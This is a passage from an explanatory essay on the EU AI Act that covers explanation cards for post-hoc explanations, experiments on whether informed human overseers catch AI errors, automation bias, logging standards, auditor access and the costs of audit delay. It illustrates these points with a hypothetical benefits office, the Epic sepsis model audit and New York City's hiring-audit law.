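*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping post-hoc explanations but requiring providers to attach a card to each one that describes how far it holds and how to interpret it. The provider can test how far an explanation holds because it has access to the model, while the recipient can only guess.

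One sample card is for a loan applicant whom a simple decision tree refused because she has no savings. It tells her that savings of 100 Deutschmarks would change the decision. It adds that any larger amount would also work, provided she does not open a checking account, but that a new job or another dependant might alter the result. Without the card, she might assume that the advice would still hold after other changes in her life.

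Another card is for a doctor who uses SHAP to understand a prediction of heart disease. It plots the SHAP values for age among the 50 most similar patients. If the values rise with age, the doctor may conclude that the predicted risk does too. But in one of the team's examples, a patient's predicted risk falls with age even though the plot rises. This happens because the contributions of other features can change as age changes. The card therefore adds two lines marking the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when only age varies. If the lines are far apart, the doctor knows not to infer from the plot that risk rises with age.

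The cards address the impossibility results, which apply when the recipient knows too little about the model. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values become informative when they come with a guarantee that they vary little among similar cases. Sometimes a card will instead show that an explanation is useless, which is still worth knowing.

The provider still writes the cards, so the conflict of interest that concerned Bordt's team remains. But the cards make some of the provider's claims easier to test. An inspector with access to the loan system could enter savings of 150 and 500 marks and see whether it grants the loan.

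The proposal's legal argument is that cards could help vendors supply the information on explaining and interpreting outputs mentioned in Article 13(3), and help deployers prepare the explanations owed to affected persons under Article 86. The benefits office might receive a card stating that the recommendation would change to a grant if the applicant's monthly income were below 900 euros and her household stayed the same. A caseworker who had just found a payslip for 850 euros could act on that.

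No single card covers every method, and the SHAP version is still quite technical. Günther's team has not yet tested the cards on users, so it is unknown whether the cards would help doctors, caseworkers or applicants draw fewer wrong conclusions.

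## Does an informed overseer catch errors?

A caseworker given an accurate explanation may still be unable to spot a wrong recommendation. The fourth premise in the argument for transparency is that information helps an overseer tell wrong outputs from right ones. The fifth is that her interventions prevent more harm than they cause. Researchers have tested both premises in experiments with thousands of people. Explanations have seldom helped people catch errors, but warnings about unusual cases and changes to the order of work look more promising.

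### Hits and false overrides

Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure how well people distinguish a target, such as a tumour on a scan, from things that resemble it. An overseer's targets are wrong outputs. Her hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that she corrects. Her false override rate, F, is the share of right outputs that she wrongly changes. The system's own error rate is e.

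Out of N outputs, the overseer removes H × e × N errors and adds F × (1 − e) × N new ones. Oversight therefore lowers the total number of errors only if:

H × e > F × (1 − e)

Put another way, H/F must be greater than (1 − e)/e. In the benefits office e is 5 per cent, so the break-even ratio is 0.95/0.05, or 19. The office makes fewer errors than it would by always following the system only if its caseworkers are more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one.

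Suppose she corrects 40 per cent of the wrong recommendations (H) and wrongly changes 5 per cent of the right ones (F). She fixes 200 of the 500 errors but spoils 475 of the 9,500 correct recommendations, so the office now makes 775 wrong decisions a month. She has skill, since she is eight times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, but right ones are 19 times as common, so she introduces more errors than she fixes. If better information raises H to 60 per cent and lowers F to 3 per cent, the total falls to 485, slightly below the 500 errors the system makes alone.

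These totals treat all errors as equally harmful. But the system's errors may mostly refuse people who qualify, while the caseworker's mistaken overrides mostly pay people who don't. If an uncorrected error does four times the harm of a wrongful override, the break-even ratio falls to 19/4, or 4.75, and even the first caseworker does more good than harm.

Signal detection theory also distinguishes between sensitivity (how well someone can tell wrong outputs from right ones) and threshold (how much evidence she wants before she overrides). On the theory's standard assumptions, a caseworker with the same sensitivity as the first but a much higher threshold might have an H of about 12 per cent and an F of 0.5 per cent.

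| Overseer | H | F | Errors corrected | Errors added | Wrong decisions | Harm, if an uncorrected error counts as 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 | 0 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Less informed | 40% | 5% | 200 | 475 | 775 | 1,675 |
| Better informed | 60% | 3% | 300 | 285 | 485 | 1,085 |
| Less informed, high threshold | 12% | 0.5% | 60 | 48 | 488 | 1,808 |

The cautious caseworker makes only slightly more wrong decisions than the better-informed one, but she lets 440 of the system's errors through. An office that tracked only accuracy would hardly notice the difference. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticizes research on AI assistance on these grounds. Such research often measures accuracy and agreement with the AI, so it can miss shifts in people's thresholds caused by interface design.

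The break-even ratio also rises as the system improves. It is 4 for a system that errs 20 per cent of the time, 19 at 5 per cent and 99 at 1 per cent. An overseer who is useful with a poor system can therefore be harmful with a good one, even if their skill stays the same.

The office can lower the break-even ratio by choosing which recommendations the caseworker reviews. In the earlier example of confidence figures, 1,000 recommendations had a confidence of 59 per cent and contained about 410 errors. The break-even ratio for that group is about 1.4. If the less informed caseworker reviewed only those 1,000, and her H and F stayed the same, she would correct 164 errors and add about 30. The office would make about 366 wrong decisions, compared with 775 when she reviews everything. An accurate confidence figure would prevent more wrong decisions here than the improvement in her judgement.

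### Seeing how the model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), one of the most careful tests of premise 4, reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. In the first, 1,250 Americans estimated the sale prices of New York apartments. A fifth of them worked alone. The rest had help from a simple model that used either two or eight features, with its formula either visible or hidden. The predictions were the same in all four versions, so any difference in behaviour between them came from how the team presented the model.

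The formula added 350,000 dollars for each bathroom. To test whether people would notice when this produced a bad prediction, the team invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. Participants who could see the formula corrected this prediction less than those who couldn't. The formula wasn't too hard to follow, since people who saw the two-feature version were better than the other groups at guessing what the model would predict.

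A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result. In both experiments, the effect was less clear for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who could see the formula estimated its price less accurately, but their estimates were not significantly closer to the model's prediction, or further from it, than other participants' estimates.

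The team suspected information overload, in which people busy with the formula might overlook a strange apartment. To test this, it showed some participants in the fourth experiment a note that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. The note helped these participants more than the formula did. Similarly, the benefits office's warning about mismatched income might help a caseworker more than a list of the model's weights.

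The participants were laypeople pricing homes, and the test of error detection used only two unusual apartments. The results are weak evidence that transparency generally makes oversight worse, but better evidence against assuming that someone who understands a model will see where it fails.

### Clinicians and biased models

Professionals might use explanations better. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read short case descriptions, including chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

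The clinicians diagnosed two cases without AI, and were right 73.0 per cent of the time. They then saw six cases with a model's prediction. The model was reasonably accurate in three, and the researchers had deliberately biased it in the other three. About half the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heatmap on the X-ray marking the areas that most influenced the model.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes some obvious clues that the AI models were biased. One model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted the bones, whose density reveals age, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

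The changes in accuracy, in percentage points compared with no AI, were:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 points. Adding heatmaps raised it by only about 2 points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so heatmaps may help somewhat. But even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians about 4 points less accurate than they were with no AI.

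Heatmaps are a crude form of explanation because they show which parts of an image influenced a model but leave the clinician to work out why those parts matter. A better method could do more, but a later review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a similar result with a related technique. Thirty-five neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent when they saw an AI's prediction, and to 88.5 per cent when they also saw an explanation, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

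### Professionals who knew that the AI could discriminate

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in which overseers were told that a model was biased, whereas the clinicians had to work this out for themselves. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose which applicant in each pair to hire or lend to.

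The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. About a third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third got advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" model that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate. They also displayed how much each characteristic had counted for or against an applicant, so a woman could have two minus signs next to "female".

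In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals followed the model's advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether the model was generic or fair. Human oversight did not prevent the generic model's discrimination. Replacing the model did more, because people who used the fair one showed less gender bias. They still showed nationality bias, since they could override the model to suit their own preferences.

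This is strong evidence that disclosure alone may not change what overseers do, but weaker evidence that they can't recognise a problem. The professionals in the experiment earned more when their chosen applicants performed better, and the generic model was more accurate, at about 91 per cent compared with 85 per cent, so some may have seen the bias and followed the advice anyway. The 13 participants who gave interviews generally put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, which supports this explanation. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the advice.

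Researchers at the University of Washington found a similar pattern when they simulated AI advice on which three of five candidates to interview. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, bias in participants' choices fell by 13 per cent when they first took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations between groups and qualities. The test gave participants information about themselves but no new information about the AI system.

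### What the experiments add up to

Single experiments can mislead, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 of them in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and each measured how people performed alone, how AI performed alone and how the two performed together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations.

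People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The second comparison matters more for premise 5. When AI alone does better than both people alone and the combination, the overseers add more errors than they remove, so H × e is less than F × (1 − e).

The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people alone beat the AI, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46). When the AI alone was better, adding people made it worse (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same set-up for different tasks:

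| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who are good at a task also seem to be good at judging when to trust the AI. In the benefits office, a caseworker who is right 90 per cent of the time on her own would therefore probably struggle to improve on a system that is right 95 per cent of the time. She might still do so on the kinds of application she judges more accurately than the system.

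Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference across the pooled experiments. Confidence figures did cut errors sharply in the benefits example above, but there the office uses them to decide which files get a review. In a typical experiment, people saw a figure beside each prediction and had to decide for themselves how to use it.

Results varied widely around this average, and most of the variation remains unexplained. The analysis also measured general performance rather than harm. An overseer and an AI together could make more errors than the AI alone and still do less harm if the overseer catches the worst ones, as the table of caseworkers shows.

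More recent work has mostly confirmed that people are poor at telling good advice from bad, but it has changed our understanding of how they fail. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgements, on subjects including skin cancer, deepfakes and criminal rearrest. When the AI disagreed with a person's own judgement, people switched to its answer only 34 per cent of the time if the AI was right, and kept their own answer 80 per cent of the time if it was wrong.

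Within these disagreements, H was 80 per cent and F was 66 per cent, a ratio of 1.2. The AI disagreed and was right in 21 per cent of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13 per cent, so the break-even ratio was about 1.6. For every 100 cases overall, people made between 16 and 17 errors in these disagreements, compared with about 13 if they had always followed the AI. These figures are averages, and in some of the datasets people with advice did beat the AI alone.

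The people in these datasets mostly trusted the AI too little, whereas Jabbour's clinicians followed bad advice too readily. These findings are compatible because someone who has already reached an answer tends to stick to it, while a clinician who is unsure about an X-ray has no firm view to defend.

Four of Berger's datasets also contained a total of 16 conditions with explanations. The team found no clear overall pattern of explanations making people better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, or more willing to accept advice.

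*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies on a closely related problem, in which human judges check an AI that they know is usually but not always right. It found that helping these judges effectively is difficult. Practice may not help either. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article in The Parliament Magazine by researchers who ran another experiment, reports that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of using it. The article also gives examples of oversight that worked, including child welfare experts in Britain who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice.

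### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

People catch more errors under some designs, several of which change the point at which they see the AI's output. In the third apartment experiment, 1,000 participants estimated every price before they learned there was a model, and could then revise their estimates. Those who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people who had first looked at the apartment without the formula were more likely to notice the extra bathrooms.

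Berger's team goes further and proposes never showing the AI's answer to the person who decides. In its "hybrid confirmation tree", a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their shared answer is the decision. Otherwise, a second person who has not been influenced by the AI breaks the tie.

The team worked out how this would have performed by combining judgements people in the ten datasets had made without AI. It beat ordinary AI advice in every dataset, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It also beat explained advice in 11 of the 16 comparisons and did worse in three, all on a task where people alone were barely better than chance. For dermatologists looking at skin lesions, explanations added nothing to ordinary advice, while the tree raised accuracy by 3 points.

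However, when the AI was wrong, the tree was nearly 12 percentage points less accurate than ordinary advice. The second person rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47 per cent of the time, often because people get the same cases wrong as an AI does. The tree was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases and the second person usually confirmed its right answers. The tree therefore reduces total errors but catches fewer of the AI's, so it is a poor choice if the AI's errors do much more harm than people's.

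Suppose caseworkers in the benefits office are right 90 per cent of the time without AI. If their errors were independent of the system's, the tree would cut wrong decisions from 500 a month to about 190, and a second caseworker would have to settle 1,400 disagreements. People and AI tend to err on the same cases, so the true number of errors would be higher than 190. Deciding all 10,000 applications from scratch at 30 minutes each would also take 5,000 hours, and the caseworkers have only 2,800, but the office could use the tree for the riskiest applications.

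Explanations could also help by making checking quicker. If the screen shows a recorded income of 2,400 euros a month and links to the payslip, the caseworker can find out in a minute whether the system misread it. But if she is told that income contributed 17.5 points to the score, she has nothing to look up. She would have to assess the application from the beginning to know whether the recommendation is right, and may reasonably decide that it isn't worth the time. Heatmaps and formulas have failed to help in experiments, but a checkable explanation might still increase the share of errors she catches.

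### Automation bias and the duty to be aware of it

Article 14 of the AI Act deals with over-reliance by requiring providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the only psychological bias the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, found no reason for this choice in the law's drafting history, and believe the Act is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly.

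Psychologists understand automation bias mainly as a problem of attention. An overseer who has seen the system get 50 applications right in a row may stop looking closely at the next one. Tiredness, a heavy workload, a confusing screen, and how accountable she expects to be for the outcome can all affect how often this happens.

Laux and Ruschemeier mainly criticize the Act for requiring awareness of automation bias rather than a reduction in it. A vendor might conclude that a paragraph in the manual is enough. They argue for a stricter reading that requires the measures to work, because Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". They concede that the wording may be weak because researchers are still unsure what causes automation bias in high-risk uses of AI and what cures it.

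The Act also puts this duty on the vendor, when the office should bear it instead, or at least share it. The vendor controls the screen and the manual, but the office decides how many files a caseworker handles and how tired she gets. Article 26 requires the office to give its overseers training and support but doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think a duty about the bias can plausibly be read into that article.

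Even a warning that caseworkers heed could increase the number of wrong decisions. Suppose the less informed caseworker responds by overriding the system more readily, without getting better at spotting its errors. Her hit rate might rise from 40 to 50 per cent and her false override rate from 5 to 8 per cent. She would then catch 50 more of the system's errors but make 285 more of her own, raising the office's wrong decisions from 775 to 1,010. Laux and Ruschemeier recognise this risk of overcorrection. They note that people also show the opposite bias, algorithm aversion, which makes them trust an algorithm too little even when it is more accurate than a person. The people in Berger's datasets would have needed a warning about algorithm aversion instead.

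An authority would find the duty hard to enforce. A caseworker's approval of one wrong refusal does not prove automation bias, because she may have read the file carefully and made an honest mistake. Proving bias usually requires evidence from many decisions, and re-enacting the work as an experiment is slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the instructions the caseworker received and the time stamps on her decisions. If she approved 60 refusals in an hour, an expert could reasonably doubt that she had read them.

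They propose that harmonised standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI, covering every relevant bias. The draft standard on human oversight goes somewhat beyond the wording of the Act. The contents list that DIN published has separate items for awareness of automation bias and testing for it, so the drafters apparently did not think a warning was enough.

### Checklists and tests of oversight

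*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways an authority could check oversight, a checklist and an experiment. A checklist might ask whether someone has told the overseer about her tendency to over-trust AI, whether she has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. An inspector could tick all three boxes for a caseworker who increases the number of wrong decisions from 500 to 775.

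An experiment would have overseers work with the system for a set period and record whether they find errors and override them correctly. This measures what Article 14 is meant to achieve, but it requires people who can run such studies, and the result may not apply in another office. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, using a test where the checklist gives no clear answer. They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, because an organisation can always justify its choices in hindsight.

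The benefits office could run a simple test by having caseworkers decide 1,200 old applications again. A senior team would already have established the correct outcomes, and 200 of the applications would carry a wrong recommendation and 1,000 a right one. This would measure H to within about 7 percentage points and F to within about 1.4. The test needs more right recommendations than wrong ones because one extra point of F adds 95 wrong decisions a month, while one extra point of H prevents only 5.

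A caseworker who knows she is being tested, and who encounters an error in every sixth file, will probably check more carefully than usual. The office would get a more realistic result by adding a few old files to her normal queue each week, though collecting enough of them would take months.

A benefits application usually has a right answer, set by the eligibility rules, but other uses of AI may not. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80 per cent of the highest group's. If the system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview, the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which breaks the provider's rule. An overseer could still judge the outcome fair, and EU discrimination law does not bind her to the provider's figure. Nobody can score her judgment as right or wrong until someone has decided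 what counts as an error.

In their full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the Joint Research Centre's Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) also recommend monitoring the decisions that people and AI reach together once the system is in use, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases. The experts and policymakers they consulted wanted regulators to prioritise assessing real outcomes over "mere rule compliance".

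One test would not settle the matter for long, because the break-even ratio moves whenever the system changes. If the vendor's next update cut the error rate from 5 to 2 per cent, the ratio would rise from 19 to 49. At the old error rate, the better-informed caseworker, with her H of 60 per cent and F of 3 per cent, reduced the office's errors from 500 to 485. After the update, she would correct 120 of the system's 200 errors but add 294 new ones, leaving the office with 374 wrong decisions instead of 200.

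## Auditability: what records and audits achieve

An auditor can compare thousands of decisions and find patterns of error that a caseworker could not see in any single application. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, distinguish between auditors employed by the organisation being audited, outside firms it hires, and third parties it has not hired, such as regulators and journalists.

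An audit is a detective control, so its value depends on how soon the auditor finds a fault and someone corrects it.

### From criteria to correction

An audit of the benefits system would have five steps. The auditor settles the criteria, obtains access, collects evidence and reaches a finding, and then the vendor and the office correct the fault. Technical documentation and logs contribute differently to each step:

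| Step | In the benefits office | Technical documentation | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | No more than 3 per cent of recommendations may be wrong | The accuracy the vendor stated, and how it tested it | Past error rates, as a benchmark |
| Access | The auditor gets records and a test copy of the system | A list of components, so that she knows what to ask for | A full list of recommendations to sample from |
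| Evidence | She checks a random sample against the eligibility rules | Earlier test results for comparison | The input, output, model version and final decision in each case |
| Finding | Too many recommendations are wrong, mostly for self-employed people | Whether the vendor knew of the weakness | When the errors began |
| Correction | The vendor retrains the model and the office reopens cases | The design choice that may have caused the fault | Which applicants to contact, and whether the errors stopped |

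According to Söderlund, the AI Act requires documentation of the development steps, the key design choices and the reasoning behind them, and the testing procedures. If the logs show that errors began with a particular version, an auditor can check the documentation for what the vendor changed.

Cen and Alur treat the finding as a statistical hypothesis test. Suppose the vendor states an error rate of 3 per cent, but the true rate is 5 per cent. In a random sample of 400 recommendations, the auditor would expect 12 errors if the vendor were right, but she will find 20 on average. Chance alone could produce slightly more than 12, so she rejects the vendor's figure only if she finds at least 19. With that threshold, she has a less than 5 per cent chance of rejecting a true figure, but only about a 62 per cent chance of catching this false one. With 1,600 recommendations and a threshold of 61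 errors, her chance of catching it rises to about 99 per cent.

Under this test, the vendor's claim stands until the evidence shows otherwise. Cen and Alur compare this to a legal presumption. A law could reverse the burden of proof and require the vendor to show that its error rate is no higher than 3 per cent. A small, inconclusive sample would then count against the vendor.

### What a log has to contain

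The AI Act requires automatic logs but leaves most of the detail to standards. Two are in preparation, and *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that neither was final in June 2026. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical specification. The European one, prEN 18229-1, connects that specification to the Act, so vendors who follow it can eventually claim a presumption of conformity.

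Slovenia's standards institute (2026) published the European draft as *AI trustworthiness framework - Part 1: Logging*. Its contents list includes events that help people analyse hazardous situations, may indicate a substantial modification, or help the deployer monitor the system. It has an item on the people involved in review only for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, and not for other systems such as the one in the benefits office.

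That omission could matter if an inspector wants to know whether a caseworker could have stopped a wrong refusal. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) argues that an inspector can answer such a question from a log only if the log's labels connect events to the relevant legal category and the log records the relationship between events on which the answer depends. To show that someone could intervene, the log must record who had authority at the moment of decision and how much time that person had.

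Suppose the benefits system's log shows that the system recommended a refusal at 14:02, user 12 approved it at 14:03, and the letter went out at once. An inspector cannot tell from this whether user 12 was a caseworker or an automated account, whether user 12 had permission to override the recommendation, or whether the system would have waited for an answer. The log would also have to record that user 12 was the assigned overseer, what permissions user 12 had at 14:02, and how long the system would have held the letter.

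A tamper-evident log would not solve this problem because, although it can prove that nobody altered the entries, it cannot supply information that nobody recorded. More entries of the same kind would not help much either. Janssen gives the example of two AI agents in one organisation, where one reads confidential documents about a deal and the other sends messages to a trading desk. Both actions are permitted. A log that lists them separately cannot show whether confidential information passed from the first agent to the trading desk, however many actions it covers.

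Janssen claims only that these features are necessary. A log could have both and still be false or incomplete, and a caseworker with authority and enough time might fail to spot the error. The criterion also doesn't cover patterns across many decisions, such as whether the system discriminates.

The argument is nearly true by definition, because a record cannot establish a fact that depends on information it lacks. Janssen accepts that the criterion may be trivial if the logs organisations already keep have both features. A planned experiment would give three panels of experts the same cases with different kinds of log and compare how many questions each panel answers correctly.

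### Who checks under the AI Act

The AI Act calls the check before sale a conformity assessment. The vendor of the benefits system does this itself, under a procedure called internal control. For AI in products such as medical devices, a notified body does the assessment if product law already requires a notified body. Providers of listed biometric systems can choose internal control if they apply harmonised standards.

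Buscemi and colleagues divide the checks an assessor might make into controls, which concern processes and safeguards, and tests, which measure how the system behaves. All seven of their checks for human oversight are controls, so none measures whether overseers catch errors.

After sale, the main responsibility passes to the market surveillance authorities. Söderlund sets out what the different bodies may see:

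| Body | When it checks | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Notified body | Before sale, where the law requires it or the provider chooses it | Documentation, data and relevant model parameters, but not source code; it may run its own tests |
| Market surveillance authority | After sale, when it decides to | Documentation, the data used for training and testing, and business premises; source code if other checks are not enough |
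| Data protection authority, ombudsman or similar body | When its work on fundamental rights requires it | Documentation; it may ask the market surveillance authority to organise tests |

The Commission's original proposal would have let notified bodies see source code too. Söderlund suggests that lawmakers removed this access because providers doubted that notified bodies would keep the code confidential.

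Söderlund also questions why medical software that makes recommendations needs an outside assessment when systems for social benefits, which might pose comparable risks, do not. The Commission can extend outside assessment to more of the listed uses. An assessment before sale would still have limits, because a model that passes on one set of data can fail on another, and some systems change after sale. Under the medical device rules, notified bodies therefore return at least once a year where periodic audits apply.

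The authorities may also lack the money and expertise to investigate many systems. Söderlund points out that the authorities enforcing European data protection law are underfunded. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Borgesius called the estimated budget for enforcing the AI Act "dangerously optimistic".

### How much an auditor should see

The Act gives authorities much fuller access than it gives the public, which Söderlund defends as qualified transparency. Confidential access protects trade secrets and keeps personal information in the training data from leaking. It also stops a vendor from using secrecy to hide careless programming or unrepresentative data. EU trade secrets law already permits disclosure to authorities when another law requires it in the public interest.

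The public then has to trust the authority. Söderlund repeats an example from Frank Pasquale, who developed the idea. The US Federal Trade Commission investigated whether Google had manipulated search results to favour its own services. It closed the investigation soon after a recommendation to sue, and published only a short statement. Pasquale suspected that political appointees had overruled the recommendation. Outsiders had too little information to judge the decision. The European Commission pursued similar allegations and fined Google 2.42 billion euros in 2017, but this does not prove the American decision wrong, since US and EU competition law differ.

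Auditors also disagree about what access they need. Black-box access means that an auditor can submit inputs and see the outputs, but nothing else. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that it leaves several kinds of fault hard to find:

- The auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so she may miss rare failures.
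- She cannot test components separately, for instance to see whether a filter is hiding a fault in the model.
- A developer who knows her tests can adjust the outputs for those cases and leave the underlying fault in place.
- She learns that an output is wrong but not much about why, which makes it harder to fix.

Suppose the benefits system misreads the income of anyone with two employers of the same name, which affects one application in 2,000. An auditor who submits 400 typical applications has only about an 18 per cent chance of including such a case. If she could read the code that matches payslips to employers, she might see the mistake directly.

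Casper and colleagues recommend two further kinds of access. White-box access lets an auditor examine the model's internal calculations and retrain it to look for hidden capabilities. "Outside-the-box" access covers code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results, which can help trace a fault to its source. To prevent leaks, developers could let auditors run tests remotely without copying the model, or work in a secure room on site. On-site inspection already happens in the nuclear industry, where the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into facilities.

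Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum every auditor should have. Black-box tests expose no code, work on any type of model, and cost less than other methods, so an auditor can repeat them often. They also let her observe the system directly, whereas documentation may describe it wrongly. But Cen and Alur accept that these tests cannot show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, so they disagree with Casper's team mostly about how much more an auditor needs. For the benefits office, black-box tests and logs would probably be enough to measure the error rate, but the vendor's files would matter more for explaining and repairing a fault.

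### The cost of delay

To see how much delay matters, suppose a single fault causes all 500 wrong recommendations the benefits system makes each month, and caseworkers follow every one. The fault is equally likely to begin at any time between two audits, and the next audit always finds it. The vendor then takes two months to correct it, while the office keeps using the system.

A yearly audit finds the fault after six months on average. With two months for correction, the office makes 8 × 500 = 4,000 wrong decisions. A monthly review finds it after half a month on average, which leaves 2.5 × 500 = 1,250. Changing the assumptions gives different totals:

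| Arrangement | Average months to find the fault | Months to correct it | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit | 6 | 2 | 4,000 |
| Monthly review | 0.5 | 2 | 1,250 |
| Monthly review, faster correction | 0.5 | 1 | 750 |
| Monthly review, immediate suspension | 0.5 | 0 | 250 |
| Yearly audit that finds the fault half the time | 18 | 2 | 10,000 |
| Monthly review that finds the fault half the time | 1.5 | 2 | 1,750 |

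An audit that has a 50 per cent chance of finding a fault will miss it once on average before finding it. That miss delays detection by a year if audits are yearly, but by only a month if they are monthly. A quick monthly review that often misses the fault therefore still prevents more wrong decisions than a perfect yearly audit. If staff need 30 minutes to check a file, a monthly sample of 400 would take 200 hours, or about 7 per cent of the caseworkers' time.

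Once the office reviews its decisions monthly, most of the remaining errors happen while it waits for the correction. Reviewing weekly would prevent only about 190 more wrong decisions, while completing the correction a month sooner would prevent 500. Suspending the system immediately would prevent up to 1,000, minus any mistakes caseworkers made without it.

The totals include harm that the office can later repair, for example by paying arrears to someone it wrongly refused. To do that, it has to know whom it refused and why. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, so an office that deleted them after six months would leave a yearly auditor with only half the year's records.

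Correction can take much longer than two months. In August 2026, New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, found that New York City had only partly carried out 2023 recommendations on how its government should use AI (McDonough, 2026, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*).

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic, an American medical-records software company, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system.

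Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The area under the curve is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. At one of Epic's recommended alert thresholds, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67 per cent. It still flagged 18 per cent of all hospital stays, and only 12 per cent of those involved sepsis.

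The team found this without seeing inside the model, because it had the scores and the patients' records. This supports Cen and Alur's argument for simple access, at least when the auditor knows the correct answers. However, the study measured missed predictions, not injuries, and doctors recognised many of the missed cases themselves.

The audit was also slow. The records ended in October 2019, the article appeared in June 2021, and the health news site STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic was overhauling the model. Hospitals that relied on Epic's figures in the meantime had a less accurate tool than they thought.

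### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of hiring software that scores or selects candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law in July 2023. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that an employer's main duties are to have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that it uses the software.

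Few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Wright and colleagues, 155 students checked 391 employers for the required documents and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13.

The researchers could not establish how many of the others had broken the law. The law applies only if the tool's output replaces human judgement, overrules it, or counts for more than any other factor, and employers decide for themselves whether this is true. Two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Outsiders therefore cannot distinguish an employer that has ignored the law from one that it does not cover, a problem the researchers call "null compliance". Employers also have a reason not to publish an audit, since it could help someone sue them for discrimination.

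*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined all 116 audits its authors could find by November 2024. The main measure in these audits is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected at the highest rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 40/50, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination.

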